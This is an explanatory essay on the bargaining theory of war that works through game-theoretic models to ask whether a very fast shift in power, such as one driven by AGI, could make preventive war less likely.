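# Could an extremely fast shift in power make war less likely?

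## How a shift in power can lead to war

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failure to reach an agreement. States can settle disputes over territory, trade and influence by negotiating or by fighting, but fighting kills people and destroys wealth. Both sides in a war would therefore have been better off agreeing at the start to the division that the war produced, and the theory tries to explain why states sometimes fail to do so. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) dates the theory's emergence to the mid-1990s. In the field's widely used textbooks, the theory has since replaced the older view that states go to war because they seek victory.

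Shifts in relative power are one of the theory's main explanations for war. When one state is gaining power relative to another, the declining state may prefer to fight the rising state early, while it still has a good chance of winning. In the standard models, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts. But a shift might be so fast that war becomes less likely again, because the declining state has no time to act.

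Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether its development could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields, is expected to shift power even more. The first premise of *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence and no other country had anything similar.

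### Why costly wars leave room for a deal

The model behind most of this work comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argued that the usual explanations were incomplete. They showed why war might appeal to a leader who expected the gains to outweigh the losses, but not why two such leaders, both aware that they would lose a lot by fighting, could not find a settlement that each preferred to war.

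His model has two states, A and B, and a stake with a total value of 1, which could be the territory between them. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The costs of war are cA for A and cB for B, measured on the same scale as the stake. On average, a war is worth p − cA to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. B will accept any division that leaves A with less than p + cB. Both states prefer any division between those two figures to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined costs.

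Fearon gives the example of two people who must split $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight would. The costs in the model are relative to the prize. Two states with little to win from each other therefore face high costs even if a war would do little damage. A very large prize makes the same amount of destruction count for less, which narrows the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

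The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling with their states, which Fearon finds plausible for nearly everyone, with Hitler as a possible exception. And the stake must be divisible. This last assumption looks the weakest, since some disputes seem to allow only one winner. In the quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, two candidates could hardly share the Spanish throne. Fearon answers that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to balance what each side gets. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When leaders cannot divide a stake, he thinks the cause is usually domestic politics and custom, and rarely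 the stake itself.

So a range of acceptable deals should nearly always exist. One reason states miss it is private information. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate or hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had contempt for Japan's forces. Japan's leaders had no good way to correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe an announcement of Japan's strength, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

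The other reason applies even when both sides have complete information. Both may prefer a deal to war, but one of them would have an incentive to break it later, and no court or police force could enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and shifts in power produce it.

### What a coming shift changes

For example, suppose two states are disputing a stake that will yield a total value of 100 over time, as a province yields taxes. The first 10 is at issue now, and the remaining 90 comes later, after power has shifted. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything still to come. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance after the shift. Any settlement falls at the middle of the bargaining range.

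Out of a total stake of 100, the declining state's share in an acceptable deal is between 50 and 70 today and between 10 and 30 after the shift. War today is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining state. The most the rising state can offer now is the entire first portion, which is 10. Later the two will divide the other 90 according to the new balance of power, and the middle of the new range gives the declining state 20% of it, or 18. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 + 18 = 28 to the declining state, which is less than 50, so it fights.

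Both states lose by fighting. Suppose they could sign a binding contract that gave the declining state 60 in all, made up of the first 10 and 50 of the later 90. The declining state would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 40 instead of 30. Without a way to bind itself, the rising state would have no reason to accept 40 after the shift, when it could get 72 of the remaining 90 through an ordinary settlement, or 62 even by going to war. The declining state can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to rely on the promise today. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) likewise emphasizes that states cannot bind themselves to deals inside the bargaining range, even though the costs of fighting ensure that such a range exists.

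The assumption about the middle of the range affects the numbers but not the outcome here.

| Who does well in the later bargain | Declining state's later share | Value of peace (war now is worth 50) | Later chance of winning at which it would keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rising state dictates terms | 8 | 18 | about 56% |
| They meet in the middle | 18 | 28 | about 44% |
| The declining state gets the most it could hope for | 28 | 38 | about 33% |

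With settlements at the middle, then, a fall from 60% causes war only if it goes below about 44%. Powell's general rule compares the shift with the bargaining surplus, which is the value that war would destroy. In the example, the surplus is 20, the two sides' combined costs. Waiting raises the value of war to the rising state from 30 to 62. This gain of 32 exceeds the surplus, so no promise that the rising state would later keep can make up for the shift.

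Fearon's own version runs over an endless series of rounds. In each round the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state gives in or fights. The rising state's chance of winning climbs once, from p₁ to p₂, and stays there. A number δ between 0 and 1 stands for how much the states value the next round compared with the present one. The declining state attacks in the first round if

δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²,

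where cB is the declining state's cost of war. The left side grows with the size of the shift. The right side shrinks as the states care more about the future, so patient states go to war over smaller shifts.

In this model, the declining state attacks because it dreads the settlement it would have to accept after the shift, not because it expects the rising state to attack it later. If it waited, there would be no war. Both sides correctly judge who is stronger today and who will be stronger tomorrow. The rising state only has to be unable to stop itself from using an advantage once it has one, even if it is not greedy or hostile by nature.

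The rising state may benefit from limiting its own growth. If it could guarantee the declining state a 44% chance of winning a later war, the two would split the stake about evenly, and the rising state would get roughly 50, compared with 30 from a war today. Fearon interprets "compensation" in classical European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals a matching gain elsewhere, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting the harsher terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now.

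The standard example is Germany before the First World War, whose leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Fearon argues that even a Russia with no plan to attack Germany or Austria-Hungary would, once stronger, have pressed harder in the Balkans, where that pressure threatened to break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have promised restraint in 1914, but nobody could have enforced the promise. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear of Russian growth made them much readier to risk war, though he stops short of saying that it caused the war.

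Jack Levy, who has written on the subject since the 1980s, is more cautious about how much the theory explains. In *Preventive War* (2011), he could think of no war for which this motive was sufficient by itself. Some declining states have not acted on it. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. The example above is best taken as an account of a pressure towards war. Its arithmetic cannot show how strong that pressure is in practice, compared with everything else that weighs on a government.

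### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a preemptive war to counter an attack it thinks is imminent. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive, for example, and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. Newspapers and politicians often confuse the two terms. So do some writers on AI, who call a strike against a rival's AGI project "pre-emptive" even though its purpose would be to prevent a future imbalance of power.

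Preemption depends on an advantage in striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Neither can trust the other to stay peaceful. In the model, no settlement is safe once striking first, instead of second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 10 each on a stake of 100, the difference would have to exceed 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often that large. He thinks they mostly narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

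The motives also differ. A state that preempts typically does not want a war but believes one is coming anyway, while a state that starts a preventive war wants it, at least in the short run, because it expects to be in a worse position later. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, observed that a declining state with little time left for other remedies is in a situation much like preemption. On this view, the state has a stronger incentive to use force, so a faster shift in power adds to the danger of war.

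### Size, duration, visibility and expectation

The phrase "a large, rapid shift" combines properties that can vary independently. The size of a shift is how much relative power changes. In the worked example it is 40 percentage points, from 60% to 20%. Its duration is how long it takes. The same 40-point shift could take twenty years of uneven economic growth or three months of technical progress. Its visibility is how much the rival can observe while it is under way. The rival will see little if the rising state arms in secret. Shifts also differ in whether the rival expected them before they began.

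Expecting a shift in power is easily confused with seeing it happen. A government may know for years that its rival is working on a new weapon, and so expect a shift, but be unable to see the shift happening because it has no idea how close the work is to success. Another government may watch a neighbour's army double without ever having thought it possible.

Levy's firmest hypotheses concern the size of the shift. The greater the rival's future advantage, the more the declining state will have to concede, and the stronger its reason to fight now. He adds that a permanent shift should be more provocative than a temporary one. He says only that speed might matter, and gives two reasons. Leaders who do not know how far the rival will rise may take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. A fast rise also leaves less time to build up arms, find allies or reach an accommodation, so fewer alternatives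 to military action remain. Both reasons assume that the declining state notices the rise while it can still act.

The example makes the same assumption in a purer form. Its shift is instantaneous, so the declining state's chance is 60% at one decision and 20% at the next, but that state knows exactly what is coming and always has a turn before the change arrives. In such a model, "rapid" means that a great deal of power moves between one decision and the next. A shift can be rapid in this sense and still leave a government time to react. Much of the case for thinking that extreme speed might bring peace depends on the difference between such a shift and one that happens faster than a government can react.

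### Three reasons why a very fast shift might not lead to war

To start a preventive war, the declining state has to recognize the shift, decide what to do and act. The time this takes is its response time. Suppose the fall from 60% to 20% takes three months and the declining state needs six to get from the first warning to an attack. By the time its forces are ready, it can no longer fight a war worth 50. It faces a fait accompli, a change completed before it could prevent it, and must either accept the result or fight over it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay cross-posted from the blog The Metasophist, makes this case for a "fast take-off", in which an AGI improves itself so quickly that rivals can no longer compete. If the stronger country achieved this first, its challenger could probably do little to stop it, and the probability of war would probably fall. The argument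 works only if the shift finishes within the declining state's response time and that state did not expect it early enough to prepare or attack before it started.

Another argument is that once the shift is over, the declining state has nothing to gain by fighting. It may bitterly regret not having fought earlier, but it can no longer fight with its old chance of winning. In the example, it now has a 20% chance of winning the remaining 90, so a war is worth 18 − 10 = 8 to it, while a settlement at the middle of the range is worth 18. The teaching site Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* gives as its first lesson that states settle after a power shift has occurred, because war is costly. "Nothing worth fighting over" means only that fighting is worse than settling, since 90 is still at stake and both sides still want it. The argument also requires the shift to be complete. If the declining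 state expects to weaken further, it must again compare a war today with a worse peace tomorrow. Both sides must also judge the new balance in roughly the same way, or the rising state may demand more than the other will give up without a fight. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* acknowledges that a fast take-off could make such agreement harder, because one side might know far more than the other about what its systems can do.

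The remaining argument is that a huge lead deters the weaker state from war more than it provokes it. An overwhelming advantage is one so large that the weaker state expects to lose any war. Once the declining state's chance of winning the remaining 90 drops below about 11%, its losses from fighting exceed what it can expect to win, and it would do better to give up the entire 90 than to fight. At a chance of 5%, the war is worth 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. Levy offers some historical support: weaker states have rarely started preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead was growing, though Japan did so against the United States in 1941. The argument holds only if the advantage is in place, and the weaker state believes in it, when that state chooses between war and peace. The weaker state must also expect defeat in every kind of war open to it, including a nuclear one. A future advantage does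 not meet this condition, because the declining state that sees it coming may still have its 60% chance of winning.

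## Models of slow and fast power shifts

Formal models of war usually divide time into rounds rather than months or years, and a shift is fast if a lot of power moves from one round to the next. Judging whether an extremely fast shift could be safer than a merely fast one therefore depends heavily on what a round represents and who can act before the power moves.

### How much power moves between two decisions

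Powell (2004) derived a general condition for this kind of war in *The Inefficient Use of Power*. In his version for states, a rising state and a declining state divide a territory that yields the same benefit every round. The rising state's chance of winning a war starts at p, climbs by Δ in each of the next T rounds and then stays constant. Both states know this from the start. In each round, the declining state either attacks or makes an offer, and the rising state can accept the offer, reject it or attack.

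As in the earlier example, the declining state compares a war at today's odds with the most it could get by waiting, which is the whole benefit of the current round and whatever its stronger rival would leave it afterwards. It attacks if

δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr,

where d and r are the costs of war to the declining and the rising state, as shares of each round's benefit, and δ is again the weight that states give to the future. When δ is close to 1, the condition reduces to Δ > d + r. If war costs each side 10% of the benefits, a shift of more than about 20 percentage points between one round and the next leads to war.

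The number of rounds, T, does not appear in the formula. A single jump of 25 points meets the condition, but a climb of 5 points a round for ten rounds does not, even though it shifts twice as much power. The slower climb may still lead to war, because the condition is sufficient for war but not necessary.

The general version uses the expected shift, in the statistical sense. If the rising state has a one-in-four chance of gaining 60 points in the next round, the expected shift is 15 points and the condition is not met. A declining state that thinks a huge shift is possible but unlikely can therefore have less reason to fight than one that faces a smaller but certain shift.

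Powell found the same mechanism in models of different conflicts. In one, a government facing a regional rebellion is usually strong but occasionally weak for a short time. The rebels fight while it is weak because it will probably have recovered by the next round, and would then take back whatever it had promised them. In another, the rich launch a coup during an economic slump, when a coup costs them little, because they expect normal times to return. Power can shift quickly in such settings, but Powell is less sure that it does so between states. His earlier work suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too little to cause war in this way, although he concedes that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find.

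The declining state always has its turn in the model before power shifts, however large Δ is, so we cannot use the model to determine whether a shift could be too fast to provoke war.

In his later paper, Powell extended the reasoning to preemption. A state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its odds of winning worsen as soon as it decides to negotiate. This shift is instantaneous, but it can still cause war because the state it would weaken can foresee it.

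Powell also revisited a model by Fearon in which states bargain over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. If each small concession makes the rising state only slightly stronger, the declining state keeps conceding and never fights. Each new demand leaves it just indifferent between war and acceptance. Conceding a mountain pass or a river crossing is more dangerous because it changes the odds abruptly. Powell shows that if war destroys a fifth of the stake, the odds must jump by at least 25 points to make fighting certain, though a state can lose far more than that in small steps without a war.

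### Slow shifts that continue for years

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger only when the declining state agrees to a concession, so the declining state can prevent the shift by refusing. It cannot do this if its rival grows by itself. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that play out over any number of rounds and found that relatively slow ones can also cause war if they persist. His condition for war is met in more cases than earlier conditions were. It also connects the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school that traces major wars to long-term changes in which a rising challenger catches up with the dominant state.

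Many small shifts in power can add up, as a numerical example shows. A province yields 100 a year, each year's income counts 3% less than the previous year's, and a war permanently costs each side 10 a year. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%, as in the earlier example, but by 4 points a year over ten years, so no single year's drop comes near the 20-point threshold.

War at the outset is worth 60 − 10 = 50 a year to the declining state. The most the rising state can offer to prevent it is the province's entire income of 100 a year for ten years. After that, the rising state could get 80 − 10 = 70 a year by fighting, so it would leave the declining state at most 30. With later years counting for less, ten years at 100 followed by 30 a year forever averages about 48 a year. This is less than 50, so the declining state does better by fighting at the outset.

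Holding the total fall at 40 points while varying its duration separates the effect of speed from that of size. At a discount rate of 3% a year, war is certain if the fall takes eleven years or less. At 1% the limit is 33 years, and at 5% it is six. If the fall takes longer, war is still possible, but the rising state could prevent it with sufficiently generous concessions. Shortening the shift always makes the declining state harder to satisfy, and the danger does not start to decrease when the shift becomes very fast.

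Adding up the whole shift also avoids a problem with the one-round test, whose result depends on how often the states negotiate. A 40-point fall over one year counts as 40 points if they negotiate once a year, but as just over 3 points if they negotiate every month. By that test alone, negotiating more often would take the same shift below the threshold for certain war. A shift that takes ten years can still count as fast if the government is patient.

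Krainin also shows that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If both states in the example know that the decline will begin in ten years, the declining state has no reason to fight yet, because its chances will be no worse next year. The two could split the income 55 to 45 in its favour, which is better for both than an immediate war. The declining state would attack when the decline was about to start. After nine peaceful years, a historian might wrongly conclude that the coming shift was harmless.

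A slow shift leaves time to change its course. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, point to a model by Schram in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's growth, which removes the need for a full war. In their own model, mainly about trade wars, the rising state keeps trade barriers in place. Both sides lose some trade, but the declining state also has less to gain by fighting over the market. They think this helps explain the relatively calm trade relations between the United States and China before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Neither method would help much against a shift that takes a few weeks.

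Slow shifts also expose the two states to danger for longer. Fogg (2009), in his MIT thesis *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, argues that both fast and slow shifts can encourage war. A fast shift pushes the declining state's leaders to act before their window of opportunity closes, while a slow one keeps the two states close to equality for longer and gives them more occasions to fight. His statistical results favoured the first effect.

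Shortening the time that two states spend near equality could still reduce the risk of war considerably. If two nearly equal states had a 2% chance each year of a crisis that ended in war, the total risk would be about 33% over twenty years but only 0.5% over three months. The shorter period would be safer unless its risk at any given moment were about eighty times higher. The bargaining models leave out this effect because war in them does not depend on chance crises.

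Powell describes a separate mechanism based on the expense of a long rivalry. A state compares the cost of deterring its rival indefinitely with the expected cost of a war to remove the threat. If war looks cheaper, the state may choose it even when the balance of power is steady.

### When the rising state would rather wait

In a 1992 model by Woosang Kim and James Morrow, war breaks out only if both the rising and the declining state are willing to fight. The equations appear in *War and Power*, course notes from Florida State University that mistakenly call the pair Kim and Powell.

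The model covers a transition of fixed length, from time −1, when the declining state is stronger, through equality at time 0, to time 1, when the rising state is stronger. At any moment the rising state can challenge the existing division of a territory. The declining state then either resists, which means war, or submits and grants what the rising state could expect to win in a war at that moment. Once it submits, it keeps submitting on steadily worse terms.

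The growth rate γ measures how quickly the rising state gains power relative to the declining state. If the declining state is neutral about risk and a war costs it C, it will resist any challenge that comes before the time

1 − √(12C/γ).

Faster growth delays this cut-off. By fighting, the declining state locks in its current prospects for the rest of the transition, whereas if it submits, its terms keep getting worse, and do so faster when γ is high. A fast-declining state may therefore still be willing to fight after its rival has overtaken it.

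Growth has the opposite direct effect on the rising state. War would lock in its prospects too, while it is still weak, so the faster it is growing, the more it gains by waiting. If the cut-off stayed the same, a higher γ would reduce the rising state's gain from any war begun before the two states were equal. But the cut-off moves because the declining state holds out longer against a faster-growing rival, so the rising state has to live with the old division for longer before it receives any concessions.

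Either effect can be larger. The table shows a case where both states are risk-neutral and the rising state holds a fifth of the territory. Fighting subtracts 0.05 from each state's payoff, on a scale where holding the whole territory throughout the transition is worth 2.

| Growth rate γ | Declining state resists until | Rising state's greatest gain from war before then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
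| 0.2 | −0.73 | −0.04 | Peace |
| 0.4 | −0.22 | 0.02 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.02 | Peace |

The rising state prefers to fight only when it grows at the middle rate. If it grows slowly, concessions will begin soon, so it waits for them. If it grows fast, it has to wait much longer, but the eventual terms are good enough to justify the wait.

A standard model can therefore produce a risk of war that first rises and then falls as the shift gets faster. The risk falls because the rising state is patient, not because the shift is over before the declining state can act. This result depends on the numbers assumed. If the rising state held only a tenth of the territory, it would also fight when the shift was fastest.

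The model also doesn't separate the speed of a shift from its size. The transition always lasts equally long, so a higher γ makes the shift both faster and larger. When γ is 0.8, the share that the rising state could expect from a war grows from 37% to 63%, but when γ is 0.2, it grows only from 47% to 53%. The model also excludes preventive attacks of the kind that Levy and Fearon describe, because the declining state can only respond to a challenge.

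### Shifts that finish before the declining state can respond

In all these models, the declining state can act before it has lost much. The calculation below drops that assumption. It extends the earlier example with a stake of 100 and does not come from a published model.

The declining state's chance of winning falls evenly from 60% to 20% over S months. It needs L months from the start of the shift to respond. With later settlements at the middle of the bargaining range, peace is worth 28 to it. A war for the whole stake would cause it losses of 10, so it does better by fighting only while its chance of winning is above 38%. Its chance falls to 38% when 55% of the shift has passed, after a drop of 22 of the 40 percentage points. The declining state therefore has a reason to attack only if L is less than 55% of S.

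If the declining state needs six months to respond, a shift that takes less than about 11 months never gives it a moment when it is both able to attack and better off attacking. In a 24-month shift, it can attack after six months, when its chance of winning is still 50% and war is worth 40 to it, compared with the 28 it can expect from peace.

These figures rest on three main assumptions: the fall is even, the declining state has one chance to respond, and it does not foresee the shift. They also depend on how well each side does in the later bargain.

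| Who does well in the later bargain | War pays while the chance of winning is above | Shift too fast for war to pay, with a six-month response time |
|---|---|---|
| The rising state dictates terms | 28% | Under 7.5 months |
| They meet in the middle | 38% | Under 11 months |
| The declining state gets the most it could hope for | 48% | Under 20 months |

A harsh rising state thus makes even a late war attractive, so it must rise faster to be safe from attack. The limit also depends on how early the fall happens. With a settlement in the middle, the limit drops from 11 months to about 8 if only a quarter of the fall has happened halfway through the period, and rises to about 20 if half of the fall happens in the first quarter of the period.

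Assuming that the declining state has only one chance to respond favors the argument that fast shifts make war less likely. Governments have several ways to attack, and a missile strike takes less preparation than an invasion. If the declining state could attack after one month, with a chance of winning 10 percentage points lower than if it had prepared fully, it would have a reason to do so in any shift longer than about three and a half months. A government with forces on constant alert might need hardly any preparation and would spend most of its response time noticing the shift and deciding what to do.

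Foresight affects the limit most. Four months' warning before the shift begins cuts it from 11 months to less than four. With six months' warning, the declining state can attack before it has lost any power, however fast the shift is. As in Powell's model, speed then only adds to the danger. Concealing the first three months of the shift raises the limit to about 16 months, though a state that knows it might miss the start has a reason to attack on suspicion.

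Wars also take time. Powell notes that the 78 wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. In the models, the odds on the day a war begins determine each side's chance of winning. In practice, a rising state that needed only a few more months might finish rising during the war, unless the attack destroyed whatever was making it stronger. A long campaign against such a state would make little sense, though a quick strike at the source of its growth might still be worth trying.

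If the response time is uncertain, the danger falls gradually as shifts get faster. Suppose the response time is equally likely to be anything from one month to twelve, with the other assumptions unchanged. The declining state then has a 100% chance of being ready while war is still worthwhile if the shift takes two years, 51% if it takes one year, 21% if it takes six months, and 6% if it takes three months.

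Combined with the ten-year example, this implies that the risk of war rises and then falls as the shift gets faster. If a 40-point shift takes several decades, the rising state has a good chance of keeping the peace through concessions. At ten years it can no longer do so, and at two years the declining state still has time to act. The risk begins to fall only when the shift takes less than about two years. Speeding up a slow shift could therefore make war much more likely. A rising state that cut a thirty-year shift to three years would move from the safer end of this range to the most dangerous part.

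The evidence for the two halves of this curve is unequal. Powell and Krainin derived the rising half from models in which both states know what is coming. The falling half follows from simple arithmetic if responding takes time, but only when the declining state did not expect the shift early enough to act. A faster shift cannot offset early warning, because a rival that has spent years preparing for a breakthrough, in AI or anything else, may be ready to respond before the shift begins.

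## Models of secret arming and faits accomplis

Many governments would have some warning of a very fast shift in power but could not be sure it was coming. They might suspect that a rival is close to a breakthrough without knowing whether it is even working on one. Whether the speed of the shift makes war less likely then depends on how strongly a government must suspect its rival before a strike seems worthwhile.

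### When a state chooses whether to arm

In the models of Powell and Krainin, the rising state grows stronger whether it wants to or not, as a country with a fast-growing economy might. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments instead. The threat of a preventive war may persuade a state not to make such an investment.

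Their model has two players, a state that could arm and a rival that would lose power if it did. In each round they move in this order:

1. The rising state decides whether to invest in arms, at a cost.
2. The declining state receives a signal about that decision. An investment may show up clearly or escape detection.
3. The declining state either attacks or proposes a division of whatever the two are disputing.
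4. The rising state accepts the proposal or goes to war over it.

The arms become usable only in the next round, so the declining state always has a turn in which it can still fight at the old odds. A war in that turn stops the shift. If neither side fights, the rising state bargains from a stronger position in the next round.

The earlier example illustrates the incentives, though its numbers are not Debs and Monteiro's. Two states are disputing stakes worth 10 now and 90 later, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 20% only if the rising state spends 5 on arms.

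If the declining state can see the investment, it attacks, because war is worth 50 to it and peace at most 28. The rising state gets 30 from that war, minus the 5 it invested, which leaves it with 25. It would have got 40 from an ordinary settlement without arming, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro found that peace always prevails in their model when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of war deters any shift large enough to justify one, and the declining state tolerates smaller shifts.

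This kind of peace leaves little historical evidence, because the declining state never has to carry out its threat. It also depends on the rising state's ability to hold back, and a country can cancel a weapons programme far more easily than it can stop its economic growth.

Now suppose the declining state cannot see whether the rising state is arming. It settles the first part of the dispute at the ordinary odds and gets 6 of the 10. If the rising state has been arming, the declining state then gets only 18 of the remaining 90, for a total of 24. The rising state gets 76, or 71 after paying for its arms, whereas it would have got 40 without arming. It is therefore tempted to complete the shift in secret and present it as a fait accompli.

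The declining state can work this out too. Attacking now is worth 50 to it, while waiting is worth 60 if no shift is under way and 24 if one completes unopposed. If the probability of a secret shift is q, waiting is worth 60 − 36q on average, which is less than 50 once q exceeds 10/36, or about 28%. The declining state may therefore attack without any evidence that its rival is arming, even if it thinks its rival probably isn't.

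Neither state can settle on a single course of action. If the rising state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, so the rising state would gain by arming secretly. But its rival would always attack if it always armed, and arming would waste money. In equilibrium, each state chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The rising state arms 28% of the time, and the declining state attacks 86% of the time. Governments don't make such decisions at random, so the percentages are better read as how unsure each side is about the other's plans.

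The chance of detection changes these figures a lot. The table assumes that a state that isn't arming never causes a false alarm.

| Chance that the declining state detects arming | Chance that the rising state arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 86% | 72% |
| 25% | 34% | 81% | 65% |
| 50% | 43% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 49% | 58% | 36% |
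| Over 67% | 0% | 0% | None |

Once the rising state has more than about a two-thirds chance of being caught, secret arming is no longer worth the risk, and the declining state need not worry about it. Below that level, the rising state arms more often as detection improves. This is because better intelligence makes a lack of evidence more reassuring, so the declining state tolerates a higher initial risk of secret arming before it attacks without evidence.

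The chance of war is so high partly because arming costs little in this example. If it cost 20 instead of 5, a declining state that could not detect arming at all would attack 44% of the time.

The ability to hide also harms the state that has it. With no detection, the rising state averages only about 31, because the declining state attacks so often, compared with 40 if it could not hide. The declining state gets 50 when its rival can hide and 60 when it cannot. Both would gain from reliable inspections, as long as the inspectors did not also reveal which sites to bomb.

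### Attacks on states that are not arming

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against rivals that are not arming. This is their most surprising finding, because one might expect a state that can easily stop a rival's programme to make fewer mistakes, since it has less to fear and can wait.

Suppose the declining state in the example can replace a full war with a precise bombing campaign, which raises the value of attacking from 50 to 55, and nothing else changes. It now attacks once its suspicion that the rising state is arming exceeds 14%, instead of 28%. The rising state knows this and arms less often. In the case without detection, it arms 14% of the time, so 86% of attacks hit a state that isn't arming, compared with 72% before. That share would be 44% if attacking were worth only 40.

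In this calculation, the total number of wars stays the same. The declining state still attacks 86% of the time, because that frequency depends on what the rising state stands to gain by arming. But the chance of a mistaken war rises from 62% to 74%, because the effective attack deters some arming and so more of the attacks are mistakes.

A declining state's great strength can thus make war more likely, because the state would lose little by attacking while it is still strong. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why powerful states sometimes attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main case. The claim that overwhelming advantage deters war applies to the weaker side, not to a stronger side that fears losing its lead.

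The declining state could be more patient than the 28% figure suggests, because that figure is for a shift that would actually be completed. If a third of secret projects failed on their own, the declining state would attack only if it were at least about 42% sure that its rival had one.

An attack can also fail. A state that has hidden its programme from foreign intelligence has often hidden the targets as well. Suppose an attack on a real programme fails half the time. When it fails, the declining state suffers both the losses of war and the shift in power, and ends up with 14. On these assumptions, it does better by attacking only if it thinks the probability that the programme exists is above 56%.

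The rising state can also make the declining state somewhat more willing to wait by offering a concession. If it gives up the entire first portion of 10, the declining state gets 64 by waiting if there is no shift and 28 if there is, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of a shift above 39%. The concession helps only by raising the payoff from waiting. It isn't evidence that the rising state is not arming, because a state that was secretly arming would make the same concession.

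Finally, a state can also use measures short of war, such as low-level conflict, to slow its rival's growth. Suppose, in the example, that sabotage lowers the declining state's payoff by 2 and halves the chance that a shift succeeds. Sabotage is then better for it than either waiting or war whenever suspicion is between 11% and 44%. Without this option, the declining state would go to war over much of that range.

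However, Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* finds that a greater ability to carry out such operations, or "hassling", can leave the declining state worse off. The rising state chooses how fast to grow but does not know how good its rival is at hassling, so it must guess how fast it can grow without provoking a response. If it thinks its rival would rather sabotage than fight, the threat of war deters it less. *Hassling as Money Burning* describes a different benefit of low-level conflict. If the low-level fighting would continue even after a larger war, it reduces what the victor would gain, so the declining state has less reason to start that war.

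### Suspicion and the speed of a shift

In Debs and Monteiro's model, arms always take a round to become usable, so a declining state that detects them can still attack before they are ready. If the arms were ready before the state could respond, detection would come too late. A visible shift that is too fast to stop has much the same effect as an invisible one. In both cases, the declining state must either attack before it knows whether the shift is happening or accept the result.

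The speed of a possible shift also affects whether the declining state attacks beforehand. For example, two possible shifts are the same size, but one would take 24 months and the other three. The declining state needs six months to respond, and it would notice the 24-month shift when it started. As calculated earlier, an attack six months into that shift would still be worth 40 to it. Waiting is therefore worth 60 if there is no shift and 40 if there is, so the state attacks at the outset only if it thinks the shift is more than 50% likely. The three-month shift would be over before the state could respond, so the threshold for attacking at the outset is 28%.

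| How likely the declining state thinks the shift is | Chance of war if the shift would take 24 months | Chance of war if it would take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20%, after the shift starts | 0% |
| 40% | 40%, after the shift starts | 100%, before it starts |
| 60% | 100%, before it starts | 100%, before it starts |

The calculation assumes that the declining state's estimate is accurate and that the rising state cannot call off the shift. Under these assumptions, extreme speed prevents war when suspicion is low. When suspicion is between 28% and 50%, extreme speed makes a possible war certain, because the declining state can no longer risk waiting for evidence.

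A state that had never thought an extremely fast shift in power possible would have no reason to attack early to prevent one. But a state that has spent years reading about the coming breakthrough might attack after only a small rise in its estimate of how likely the shift is, and it would struggle to check the rising state's reassurances in time.

### Seizing what is in dispute

Debs and Monteiro use "fait accompli" to mean the completed power shift. More often the term describes a seizure, as when a state occupies an island and leaves its rival to decide whether to fight for it. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) models a state dissatisfied with the division of some territory, which can either open negotiations or take part of the territory.

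Negotiating would normally be better than seizing territory, which is costly and could lead to war, but opening talks warns the other side. A 2016 article on the website War on the Rocks summarized Tarar's explanation as a commitment problem, in which the challenger seizes territory because it doesn't trust the defender not to make military preparations.
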